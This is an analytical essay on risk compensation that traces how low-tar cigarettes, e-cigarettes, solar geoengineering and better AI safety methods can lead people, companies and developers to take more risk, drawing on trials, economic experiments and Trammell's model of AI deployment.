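Manufacturers got low tar readings mainly by cutting tiny holes in the paper around the filter. The testing machine holds the cigarette without covering the holes, so air comes in through them and dilutes the smoke. If air makes up half of each 35 ml puff, the machine draws only 17.5 ml of smoke, and the tar reading falls by about half. Smokers can easily cover the holes with their lips or fingers, and then they get the full 35 ml of smoke. Drawing harder also pulls in a larger share of smoke.

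Manufacturers could also lower the reading by making the machine take fewer puffs. A longer paper overwrap around the filter makes the machine stop sooner, but a person can still smoke the tobacco under it. In 12 best-selling Canadian brands, the average number of puffs fell from 9.8 to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974, while tar fell from 22 mg to 19 mg.

Smokers mostly smoke for nicotine, and when a cigarette delivers less of it, they take larger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, block the filter's ventilation holes or smoke more cigarettes. Low-tar brands still contained plenty of nicotine. Some of those with the lowest nicotine rating, 0.1 mg, had 8.7 to 11.2 mg in their tobacco, compared with an average of 10.2 mg for American brands. Tar comes with the nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who takes in more nicotine also takes in more tar.

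This behaviour, which the monograph calls compensation, differs from risk compensation. People who compensate for nicotine are satisfying an addiction, and they would do it even if they had never heard that the cigarette was safer. Risk compensation would be involved only if people kept smoking, or started, because of the low tar rating.

### What smokers gained

The National Cancer Institute gives the average machine readings for American cigarettes, weighted by sales.

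| Reading per cigarette | 1968 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar | 21.6 mg | 12.0 mg | −44% |
| Nicotine | 1.35 mg | 0.89 mg | −34% |
| Tar per mg of nicotine | 16.0 mg | 13.5 mg | −16% |

The last row matters most. If smokers took in as much nicotine as before, and the machine's tar-to-nicotine ratio held for them, they would have taken in about 16% less tar, not 44% less. Even the 16% is doubtful, because the ratio differs little between brands when researchers set the machine to mimic how people smoke.

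The best evidence of what smokers actually took in is their blood level of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Among smokers in the general population, that level bore little or no relation to the rating of the brand they smoked. The monograph concluded that people who switch brands of their own accord appear to compensate completely, though such people are hard to study. In laboratory experiments, where researchers choose the brand and the timing, compensation is considerable but takes time to develop.

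The evidence on disease is more mixed. Several early studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* (1970) predicted that smokers at the time should be less likely to develop lung cancer than those of 1950, unless they smoked more cigarettes. But lung cancer death rates among white American men kept rising until 1990, and in 2001 they were still rising among women, who were more likely to smoke low-yield brands. In two large American Cancer Society studies run more than 20 years apart, smokers in the later study used cigarettes with much lower ratings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked.

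The National Cancer Institute suggests two reasons why the early studies may have misled people. Smokers who chose low-tar brands tended to worry about their health, so more of them may have later quit or cut down. The studies also usually compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If a man switched from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 30 low-tar ones, such a study would compare him with someone who smoked 30 regular ones, making his switch look safer than it was.

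These explanations are plausible, but the monograph does not prove that they account for the whole difference, so its case on disease is weaker than its case on exposure. It found no convincing evidence of a benefit, and it argued that anyone who claims one should have to prove it, because a false claim may stop people from quitting.

### What the companies knew

The monograph draws on the tobacco companies' internal documents, some 33 million pages of which litigation had made public. It cites a 1961 memo by Hugh Wakeham as evidence that companies realised early on that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake. Companies also found that smokers gave up brands that really did deliver less nicotine. They therefore designed cigarettes that gave a low reading on the machine but a full dose to anyone who puffed harder. By 1975, according to another memo, tests on real smokers had shown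 that Marlboro Lights delivered as much tar and nicotine as regular Marlboros.

The companies had other options. Their documents describe filters that would remove particular poisons, and catalysts such as palladium that reduced carcinogens in the smoke. But the companies publicly denied that smoking caused any disease, so they could hardly advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous.

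The United States government sued the major manufacturers in 1999 under civil racketeering law. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. Her opinion contained over 4,000 findings of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). More than 240 of its pages dealt with light and low-tar cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Companies Ask Court to Allow…*. According to headings reproduced in the same organisation's *Judge Kessler's Findings*, the companies knew that compensation was nearly complete and that the FTC method was flawed, but publicly denied both. They also recognised internally that smokers used low-tar claims as an excuse not to quit.

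Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling. On appeal, the companies argued that they had admitted for years that low-tar cigarettes "may not be safer". In 2009 the appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability, along with almost all the remedies, including a ban on terms such as "light" and "low tar" and an order to publish corrections. Kessler had refused the companies' request to keep using the terms overseas. The corrections did not run as advertisements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

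### Whether reassurance kept people smoking

Low-tar cigarettes clearly failed, or all but failed, the second of the five conditions, that the measure lowers harm per use. Whether they also failed the third depends on how many people kept smoking, or started, because low-tar cigarettes existed.

There is good evidence that the companies wanted smokers to switch to low-tar cigarettes instead of quitting. Kessler, quoted by CNN Money (2006), wrote that they distorted the truth about these cigarettes "so as to discourage smokers from quitting". A 1977 Brown & Williamson document published by the Senate Commerce Committee describes recent switchers as people who had reduced their tar and nicotine "instead of quitting". There is also good evidence that smokers felt reassured. In American surveys, about 30% of people who smoked light cigarettes and nearly half of those who smoked ultra-lights said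 they chose them partly as a step towards quitting.

Evidence that the reassurance reduced quitting is much weaker. Some survey data suggest that people who chose light cigarettes for their health were less likely to quit than regular smokers. But the National Cancer Institute suggests that low-tar smokers may have quit more often, which would explain part of the early disease findings. Both comparisons have the same selection problem as the Canadian needle exchange cohorts, because smokers chose their own brands. Suppose 20 out of 100 worried smokers would have quit if they had no light brand to switch to, but only 12 quit after switching to one, while 8 out of 100 unworried smokers quit. The light brand has kept eight people smoking, even though its smokers quit more often than the unworried smokers.

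The monograph says only that the marketing "may" impede quitting and encourage people to start. That is a fair reading, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people it affected. But under the break-even formula, even a small number matters. If harm were proportional to tar and the machine measurements had been right, smoking could have risen by 80% before total harm returned to its old level. With the 16% cut, it could have risen by only about 19%. If there was no cut, every person the label kept smoking added to total harm.

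### Nicotine without smoke

A product that separates nicotine from smoke avoids this problem. People who find an e-cigarette weak can puff harder and get more nicotine without tar, because the liquid contains no tobacco leaf and nothing burns. The vapour is not harmless, however.

The latest review of trials, Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, appeared in August 2026 and covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers. About 10 in 100 people who used nicotine e-cigarettes stopped smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 in 100 who used nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. The reviewers rate the evidence for this comparison, which comes from 11 studies, as high-certainty. About 8 in 100 people quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 in 100 with nicotine-free ones, which suggests the nicotine itself helps. The comparison with little or no support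 is less certain because participants knew which they were getting.

The effect is real but modest, and about 90 in 100 people had not stopped smoking at six months. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026), respiratory pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh says the trials do not show vaping to be better than a nicotine patch combined with a faster-acting product and counselling. Many people also stay on nicotine. In the 2025 edition of the review, 54% of those who used e-cigarettes to quit were still using them at six months, according to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025). That is disappointing if the goal is to reduce use, but not necessarily if the goal is to reduce harm, provided that long-term vaping is much safer than smoking. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the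 review's senior author, says there is "very strong evidence" that vaping is substantially less harmful, but the safety data beyond two years are limited.

Sweden has much longer experience with snus, a moist tobacco that people hold under the lip. The European Union banned its sale in 1992 but exempted Sweden, where many men use it. Swedish men smoke unusually little, and their death rate from lung cancer has long been among the lowest in Europe. Unlike the e-cigarette trials, this evidence covers disease in a whole population over decades. But it can't establish how much of the effect is due to snus, since Sweden also taxed cigarettes and restricted smoking, and smoking also fell among Swedish women, few of whom used snus. Snus is also not harmless, particularly in pregnancy. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed one manufacturer to advertise that people who use its snus instead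 of cigarettes have a lower risk of several diseases, including lung cancer. The company had to persuade the regulator before making this claim, which makers of light cigarettes did not have to do.

The main objection to e-cigarettes is that they may attract young people who would never have smoked. Asthma + Lung UK, a British charity, supports vaping as a way to quit but wants urgent action against flavours and packaging that appeal to children. Vaping among American high-school students rose steeply in the late 2010s and has since fallen substantially. The trials Cochrane reviewed can't test the objection because they recruited adults who already smoked, much as studies of needle exchange followed people who already injected drugs.

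Whether such uptake could cancel the gain depends on how harmful vaping is. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, a smoker who switches completely avoids 95% of the harm, and 19 new vapers would cancel that gain. If it does 20% of the harm, four would. Both percentages are illustrative. The actual number needed would be lower, because a teenager has more years of vaping ahead than a middle-aged smoker has years of smoking left to avoid. It would be lower still if some of the teenagers moved on to cigarettes, but higher if vaping kept others from starting to smoke.

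### Who measures, and what the seller gains

Low-tar cigarettes passed an official, uniform and public test. Health authorities relied on it in good faith, and Australian packets carried tar figures from a similar machine test until 2006. Independent measurement did not protect smokers, because the test measured what a machine inhaled, not what people inhaled. *Protecting public health and the environment* (2023) describes a recent Dutch dispute over the same flaw, in which a Rotterdam court accepted that the standard machines understate what smokers of ventilated cigarettes inhale. E-cigarette trials count people who have stopped smoking, a measure much closer to the outcome that matters.

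The companies had measured how people actually smoked these cigarettes. The 1975 memo on Marlboro Lights came several years before the public studies cited in *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes* (1984), which found almost complete compensation for nicotine. The seller had the right answer and no reason to publish it, and the same could happen when AI developers test their own safety measures. Outside researchers could catch the error only because they could buy the cigarettes and test smokers' blood.

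Industry funding is less of a problem for the e-cigarette evidence. Eight of the 75 trials that reported their funding had support from tobacco or vaping companies, and removing those eight did not change the conclusions, according to CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* (2026), a summary by a medical practice.

Even an accurate test doesn't change the seller's incentives. A cigarette company lost customers if a low-tar brand really delivered less nicotine, and kept them if it only appeared to. A vape company can profit from a real reduction in harm, since it gains a customer whenever a smoker switches. But it earns just as much when a fifteen-year-old who has never smoked starts vaping, which quitting trials don't measure.

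## Solar geoengineering and the fear that it would weaken emission cuts

Smoking mainly harms the smoker, whereas greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they come from. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so much of the damage will fall on people not yet born. Solar geoengineering is a proposal to reduce that damage without requiring anyone to burn less fuel. It would reflect a small part of sunlight back into space, cooling the planet without removing the greenhouse gases.

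The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release fine particles at high altitude. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two in a similar way. Lin (2013), a legal scholar, distinguishes such methods from carbon dioxide removal, which addresses the cause of warming by taking the gas out of the air. Reflecting sunlight would do little to stop CO2 from acidifying the sea, and it might damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall. Aerosol injection is attractive because it would work quickly and cost little compared with replacing the world's power plants and vehicles.

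Nobody has yet tried solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate, but research is growing. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years. Anja Chalmin, who writes for Geoengineering Monitor, a website critical of the technology, reports that funding almost tripled in 2025 and that Stardust Solutions, a for-profit start-up, raised $60 million for outdoor experiments.

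In climate policy, "mitigation" means cutting emissions. Many researchers fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken it, an effect they call moral hazard or mitigation deterrence. This is a form of risk compensation, in which emissions are the amount of use and the damage from each tonne is the harm per use. The timing differs from the earlier cases, because governments could delay emission cuts in expectation of a cooling technology that never arrives, whereas drivers respond to brakes their cars already have. Every extra tonne would then add to total harm, with no reduction in the harm per tonne to offset it.

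### Surveys and a test with real money

Many people asked about geoengineering share the fear. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk et al., 2016) reviews earlier surveys and focus groups in which people worried that it would become an excuse for carbon-intensive lifestyles. But most respondents in a 2011 survey opposed using it as such an excuse themselves. In a 2015 survey experiment, people who had read about climate engineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than people who had not.

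Newer studies also mostly find little effect. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report that balanced messages about solar geoengineering do not reduce average support for emission cuts. But the average could stay the same if some people became more supportive and others less, and people can tell a researcher that emission cuts matter without giving anything up. An experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users instead measured support for an environmental charity, and found that messages about geoengineering made little difference except when the messenger or the framing was extreme.

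In 2015, Merk and colleagues recruited people in Germany online and gave them €10 each. Participants could keep the money or buy carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kg of CO2. Before participants chose, the researchers randomly assigned them to read one of three texts.

| Text | People | Average offsets bought (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, emission cuts and adaptation | 243 | 4.00 (3.51–4.49) |
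| The same, plus aerosol injection with its risks and benefits | 211 | 4.59 (4.06–5.13) |
| The same, plus expected future climate change | 204 | 4.22 (3.70–4.74) |

The third text was a check on whether people respond to just reading more about the climate, and it had no clear effect. People who read about aerosol injection bought the most offsets, but the raw differences are not statistically significant. After adjusting for education, attitudes and other factors, Merk and colleagues estimate that the text on aerosol injection raised purchases by a statistically significant 0.77 offsets.

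The adjusted figure deserves some caution because the attitude questions came after the text, which may have changed the answers that the researchers then adjusted for. They also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for taking less than 12 minutes, and exclusions after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The raw figures are a safer basis for a narrower conclusion. By a rough calculation from the intervals in the table, the effect of reading about aerosol injection lies between a fall of about 0.1 offsets and a rise of about 1.3. That is good evidence against a large fall, at least for one small purchase right after reading a balanced text.

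A measure can make people relax only if they expect it to work, so the best test comes from participants who thought aerosol injection would be effective. They did not buy significantly fewer offsets than people who had not read about it, but they were only part of a group of 211, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall. The increase in purchases came mostly from people who doubted that the technology would work or could not judge. Merk and colleagues suggest that these people saw aerosol injection as a threat and wanted enough emission cuts to make it unnecessary.

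### Games with a shared disaster

A person buying offsets alone does not face the strategic problem of climate policy, in which each country benefits when others cut emissions and might prefer to leave the cutting to them. Economists simulate this problem with games played for real money. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 students into groups of three that faced a coming disaster in the game. Each player had 100 units of currency and could invest some of it to protect the whole group. In some sessions, players could also use a free technology after the first five rounds to reduce the remaining damage. Using too much or too little of it was costly, and players differed in how much they wanted.

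The two groups invested almost the same amount on average in the first five rounds. After that, average investment was 41.0 among players who had the technology and 32.6 among those who did not. Having the technology therefore seems to have increased cooperation, even though players could have relied on it instead of cooperating.

*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports a later game that varied how dangerous the technology was. The 104 participants played in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token a player gave up protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so a group that gave up 100 was completely safe. If a group gave up fewer, any single player could deploy the technology. If it worked, everyone in the group kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, they lost them all.

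| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% |

Players contributed more when the technology was likely to ruin them, presumably because they feared that somebody would use it. That fear was reasonable, since about 15% of players chose to deploy the technology even when it had a 50% chance of failing. If players decided independently, about half of the groups that fell short would have included at least one player who chose to deploy it.

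The 90% row comes closest to a safety measure that works, and it is the only one in which contributions fell, by 16%. The fall is not statistically significant, but 36 group results are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Contributing somewhat less would also not have made these groups worse off on average. Using the average contributions, a group without the technology kept roughly 95 tokens, while a group that deployed the 90% version could expect about 121, though it also had a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

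Fear of the technology can't explain every result. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline used a technology that might fail but could do no harm. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use it, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected them to contribute less and so held the technology back, although everyone would have been better off with it. The governor of Maine made a similar prediction about drug users when he vetoed naloxone bills.

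### Governments, fuel companies and climate models

Christine Merk and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on citizens does not show whether policymakers or interest groups would do less to cut emissions because of geoengineering. Each participant gave up at most €10, while a coal company could use the prospect of cooling to defend its whole business. In a later brief, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Merk and the economist Gernot Wagner call the crowding-out of emission cuts "clearly real" and expect vested interests to exploit it. This is consistent with her experiment, because governments may relax their efforts even if their citizens would not.

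Duncan McLaren, a climate policy researcher at Lancaster University, has described how emission cuts could be weakened without anyone intending it. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Nils Markusson trace five ways of stating climate goals since 1992, from stabilising greenhouse gases to limiting temperature. They argue that each came with the promise of a technology that would make the goal cheaper to meet later.

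Carbon capture, which would catch up to 90% of a power station's CO2, is one example. Modellers included it in the computer models that search for the cheapest way to meet a target. The cheapest route then kept fossil fuel power stations for longer, and governments let companies build new ones that were "ready" for capture equipment. Companies installed hardly any of it. Later models relied on bioenergy with carbon capture, in which plants absorb CO2 as they grow and power stations burn them and capture the CO2. This was expected to reverse emissions later, so the models could meet a target even if governments had delayed.

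The models' results favour delay partly because the models discount future costs, counting them as smaller than the same costs today. Suppose removing a tonne of CO2 in 50 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the model counts this as about $26 now. If the model assumes removal will be available, later removal will therefore replace any present emission cut that costs more than about $26 a tonne. If removal turns out not to be available, the emissions will already have happened.

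McLaren and Markusson expect solar geoengineering to enter the models next, because climate targets are stated as temperatures and the technology acts directly on temperature. McLaren and Corry (2021), in *The politics and governance of research into solar geoengineering*, add that assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, can make scenarios that include it look normal. Researchers have reason to produce results that fit political targets, and the scenarios leave little room for radical economic change. Once such scenarios seem normal, a government can present slower emission cuts as the scientific plan.

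This account gives a plausible mechanism but no way to measure its effect, since politicians who disliked costly emission cuts might have found another reason to delay them if nobody had invented carbon capture. *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) tried to estimate the size of the effect, but for carbon removal. Solar geoengineering might be cheaper and quicker to use, so it could reduce the harm from each tonne emitted as well as weaken efforts to cut emissions, whereas unbuilt carbon capture could only weaken those efforts.

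*Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, defends research because solar geoengineering might be the only way to avert catastrophe if emission cuts fall short. Research could also expose the technology's limits, making it a weaker excuse for cutting emissions less. But that works only if governments pay attention to those limits, and the history of carbon capture gives little reason to expect that they will.

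The third condition, that use does not rise enough to cancel the gain, is therefore quite well supported for individuals, but there is little evidence either way for institutions. Institutions matter more here because they set carbon taxes and build power plants. AI developers compete for customers, so they resemble fuel companies more than they resemble people in an online panel.

### Termination shock

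Particles in the upper atmosphere fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had masked would return, much of it within a decade or two, which researchers call termination shock. For example, if greenhouse gases had added enough heat to warm the planet by 3°C and geoengineering was holding the rise to 1.5°C, people and ecosystems would have to adapt to much of the other 1.5°C within a few decades. The planet would warm much faster than if geoengineering had never started, whereas the clients of a syringe programme that closes go back to roughly the risk they faced before.

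A shock of this kind requires a long interruption, so a country could prevent one by keeping spare aircraft and restarting within months. It could also phase the cooling out slowly. But this assumes governments cooperate and trust one another for as long as the programme lasts, which might be more than a century. War or economic collapse could stop the flights and also prevent anyone from resuming them.

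*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) examines this dependence with an economic model. (A put is a financial contract that protects its owner against a fall in prices.) If geoengineering starts at a known level of CO2 and is certain to continue, it lowers the carbon tax and discourages research into clean energy and carbon removal. The lower tax is sensible in the model because each tonne of CO2 does less damage. If geoengineering might stop, however, an extra tonne can do more damage than it would without geoengineering, presumably because that tonne adds to the warming that would return.

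In the model's main version, geoengineering holds back research on carbon removal, the obvious way to end the dependence, until CO2 reaches 706 parts per million, about two and a half times the pre-industrial level. Removal also lowers the carbon price, which encourages new emissions and can prolong the dependence. The 706 figure depends on the model's assumptions, and there are no data from a real programme to check it against.

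The risk of a sudden stop also lowers the break-even point. If geoengineering were certain to halve the harm per tonne, emissions would have to double to cancel the gain. If there were instead a one-in-five chance that it would stop suddenly and leave the harm per tonne at twice its original level, the expected harm per tonne would fall by only 20%, and a 25% rise in emissions would cancel the gain.

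### Who chooses, and who could correct a mistake

The fourth condition, that the remaining harm falls mainly on those who choose the activity, already fails for emissions. Geoengineering would add a choice that one country could make for all the others. In the 2022 game by Cherry and colleagues, the highest level of cooling any player chose applied to the whole group. The average level was about 25% above the level that was best for the group, and in about 80% of cases the player who wanted the most cooling was responsible.

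Critics fear that the side effects of solar geoengineering would fall mainly on poorer countries, though these countries also tend to suffer most from warming. McLaren and Corry cite some studies in which people there were more open to geoengineering, though still cautious, and others that found deep reluctance. People who are not yet born cannot express a view. Catriona McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, argues that research could lock the world into deployment and so recklessly endanger them, although well-aimed rules could slow or stop this lock-in.

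The fifth condition is that mistakes can be seen and corrected, and both are in doubt. Scientists would probably notice damage to the ozone layer but would find it much harder to tell whether geoengineering had slowed emission cuts. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that nobody could compare the result with a world that had never had the technology. Likewise, nobody knows whether more attention to adaptation, such as building sea walls, has reduced efforts to cut emissions.

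Correcting a mistake would also be slow, because governments could not simply stop the cooling once it was masking a lot of warming. Experiments can't settle in advance whether solar geoengineering would weaken emission cuts. So far they have measured how people respond to a description of the technology or a game about it, and no government or company has yet had to decide how much to emit while a working version cooled the planet.

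## How AI developers might respond to better safety methods

AI developers are better placed than most people to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, because they choose how capable a system to release and usually earn more from a more capable one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, may already be an example. It makes systems more reliable, so companies may have released more capable ones than they otherwise would have, though nobody has shown this. Most work on the question uses economic models, which can show the conditions under which better safety methods would backfire.

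### One developer and a risky system

The economist Philip Trammell published the simplest of these models in 2024. It has a single developer, whose AI system either causes a catastrophe that wipes everyone out or does no harm. Three quantities matter:

- C is capability, meaning how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. At C = 0 the developer deploys only what carries no risk.
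- S is the amount of safety work, which people outside the company do before the developer chooses C.
- k is the value the developer places on life without the system, on a scale where the catastrophe counts as zero.

Trammell measures capability by what it is worth, so each extra unit of C adds one unit to the developer's payoff if there is no catastrophe. The probability of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

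and the developer's expected payoff is P × (C + k). The exponent works like the total-harm formula, with C as the amount of use and 1/S as the harm per use. Doubling the safety work therefore halves the harm per unit of capability.

How much capability does the developer choose? A small increase in C raises the value of surviving in the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving in the proportion 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is therefore

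C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this into the survival formula gives

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, P falls as S rises, so more safety work makes catastrophe more likely. The table shows this for k = 1. Its last two columns also cap capability at C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
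| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

If safety work increased from S = 2 to S = 4 and the developer kept capability at 1, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 39% to 22%. Instead the developer triples capability and the risk rises to 53%, which offsets about 180% of the reduction that the safety work would have produced. This choice is rational for the developer because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, and it values the added capability more than the safety it gives up.

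The result depends on k. A positive k means that the developer considers ordinary life without the system better than a catastrophe, which is surely the usual case. When there is very little safety work, such a developer would rather keep ordinary life than risk it by deploying the system. With safety work at S = 0.01, for example, deploying even a capability of C = 0.1 would leave a survival chance of about one in 22,000. More safety work makes deployment worth the risk to the developer. If k is zero, capability rises exactly in step with safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer considers life without AI worse than extinction.

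Trammell assumes that outsiders finish their safety work before the developer responds, the order that leaves the most room for compensation. If the developer had already fixed its level of capability, extra safety work could only help. Reality lies between these cases because companies take time to respond, and the risk is lower until they do. The model also omits crowding out, in which a company does less safety work because outsiders are doing it.

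### Why more safety work eventually helps

If capability has no limit, the developer can always take a bigger gamble. Real developers face limits because larger systems cost more to build and run, and beyond some size a system would not be worth having even if it were perfectly safe. In the last two columns of the table, the developer reaches its limit at S = 4. Further safety work cannot lead it to deploy more capability, so survival rises.

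As safety work increases, the chance of survival therefore falls at first and then rises. Trammell's example is flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common and so caused accidents that would not otherwise have happened. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because there was little left to gain by flying recklessly, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and no safety video.

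On the left side of the U-shape, better safety methods lower the chance of survival. With the numbers above, survival falls when S goes from 2 to 4 and gets back to 0.61 only at S = 6. It reaches 99% at S = 300 and never quite returns to the certainty of S = 1. A researcher who expects others to carry the work through to the right side can still justify the early steps, but only by relying on what other people will do.

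Trammell also thinks the sharp turn at the limit is unrealistic. In practice, a developer near its limit would still respond a little to better safety. Similarly, making planes 1% safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless or increase the miles flown, but by less than 1%.

### Carrots, potatoes and heroin

Economists would compare Trammell's developer to a shopper who spends a fixed budget on carrots and potatoes. If the government funds better carrot farming and carrots become cheaper, she will probably not buy fewer carrots, but she might spend the savings on more potatoes or replace some potatoes with carrots. The effect on potatoes depends on how readily she substitutes carrots for them.

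A developer that values both capability and survival gives up some chance of survival for each unit of capability it adds. Safety work reduces that loss, so it acts as a subsidy for capability, and a government that wanted to raise survival would be subsidizing the wrong good. If the developer gets no value from surviving without capability (k = 0), it uses the whole safety gain to add capability, and its chance of survival does not change. If it does get some value from this (k > 0), it is more willing to trade survival for capability, so better safety methods lead it to add enough capability that its chance of survival falls. Near the limit on capability, the developer gains little from adding more, and safety work does raise its chance of survival.

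The size of the response to better safety methods should depend on how much safety concerns are holding an activity back. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol but has far fewer users, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. Heroin also kills fewer people than alcohol does. Trammell thinks that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually cause more deaths than alcohol does now, so the increase in use would more than cancel the safety gain.

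The prediction is plausible but assumes that danger is the main thing keeping people off heroin, when the law, price and stigma also deter them. No harm reduction programme has reduced the danger by anywhere near as much as the thought experiment supposes. Needle exchange and naloxone each remove part of the danger but leave the addiction, so their record neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. The thought experiment is right about whose behaviour matters, since most of the extra deaths would be among people who do not use heroin today.

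Trammell cites Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) for evidence of especially strong risk compensation in NASCAR, the American stock car series. Going slightly faster can win a race, so NASCAR drivers have much more reason than ordinary commuters to trade extra safety for speed. An AI company trying to beat its rivals is more like a racing driver than a commuter.

### Whether developers are holding back

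The main objection to applying the model to AI came from a reader who replied to Trammell when he published it. The reader argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that fear of a catastrophe is keeping developers from building and selling much more than they do now. The reader did not think developers were restrained in this way, and thought they might never be. In that case, safety work would simply reduce risk.

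Trammell largely agreed. He said he did not know whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI, and edited his introduction to make that clear. He guessed that safety concerns were not holding capabilities back much in 2024, since even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this could change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

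Developers' behaviour may have begun to change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that several heads of American AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and that some companies have paused part of their work. A company that stops until it has better safeguards, and then restarts, has made its capability work depend on its safety work. This is sensible, but Trammell's model predicts compensation under that condition.

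The same reader also raised the problem of disagreement among developers. If most hold back but one thinks the danger is small, that one is likely to press ahead and expose everyone to the result. Safety research that shows how large the risks are, and how much each measure reduces them, makes such an outlier less likely. The reader thought that much technical safety work did this, not only evaluations, which test what a system can do and how dangerous it is. Such work could be valuable even if developers would fully offset an ordinary safety improvement. Trammell replied that this would be good news if true, and that the worry about compensation would then be a reason to keep safety work informative about risk.

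I expect most projects to do some of both, because a method that makes a system safer also teaches people something about its dangers. But the lesson may be wrong. Trammell shows that a developer's mistakes about safety can strengthen or weaken compensation. If a developer always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it takes more risk throughout, but the direction of its response doesn't change. Compensation gets stronger when the developer overestimates how much each improvement adds, as smokers did with low-tar cigarettes.

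Trammell therefore suggests favouring work that is more effective than people think, and work that developers will take a long time to exploit. He also suggests improving the safety of moderately capable systems that companies were going to release anyway, without doing as much for the more dangerous ones they were holding back. He gives one reason to ignore this advice, which is that fewer people work on the most capable future systems, so an extra researcher may add more there. Rules that limit capability would avoid the problem more directly, since a developer at a legal limit cannot use its safety gains to build more capable systems.

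### Competition and small safety gains

AI developers that hold back for safety lose ground to rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova et al., 2022) is an interactive model of this problem. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, though not all, and tell every company and government how to do it. The group asks why the systems that companies deploy several years later are as risky as before.

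The model starts with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company willing to accept more risk can build a more capable system and earn more if nothing goes wrong, much as an investor accepts risk for a higher expected profit. A safety breakthrough moves the curve outwards. Companies could keep the same performance and be safer, but they can also move along the new curve towards higher performance to beat their rivals.

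Suppose two companies each sell a system with a performance of 10 and a 5% risk of disaster. A new method cuts the risk at that performance to 2%, but it also allows a performance of 12 at the old risk. If one company moves to 12, it takes the other's customers, so both move. They end up level with each other again, with better products and the same 5% risk. (The numbers are mine, and in the model the companies might stop anywhere in between.)

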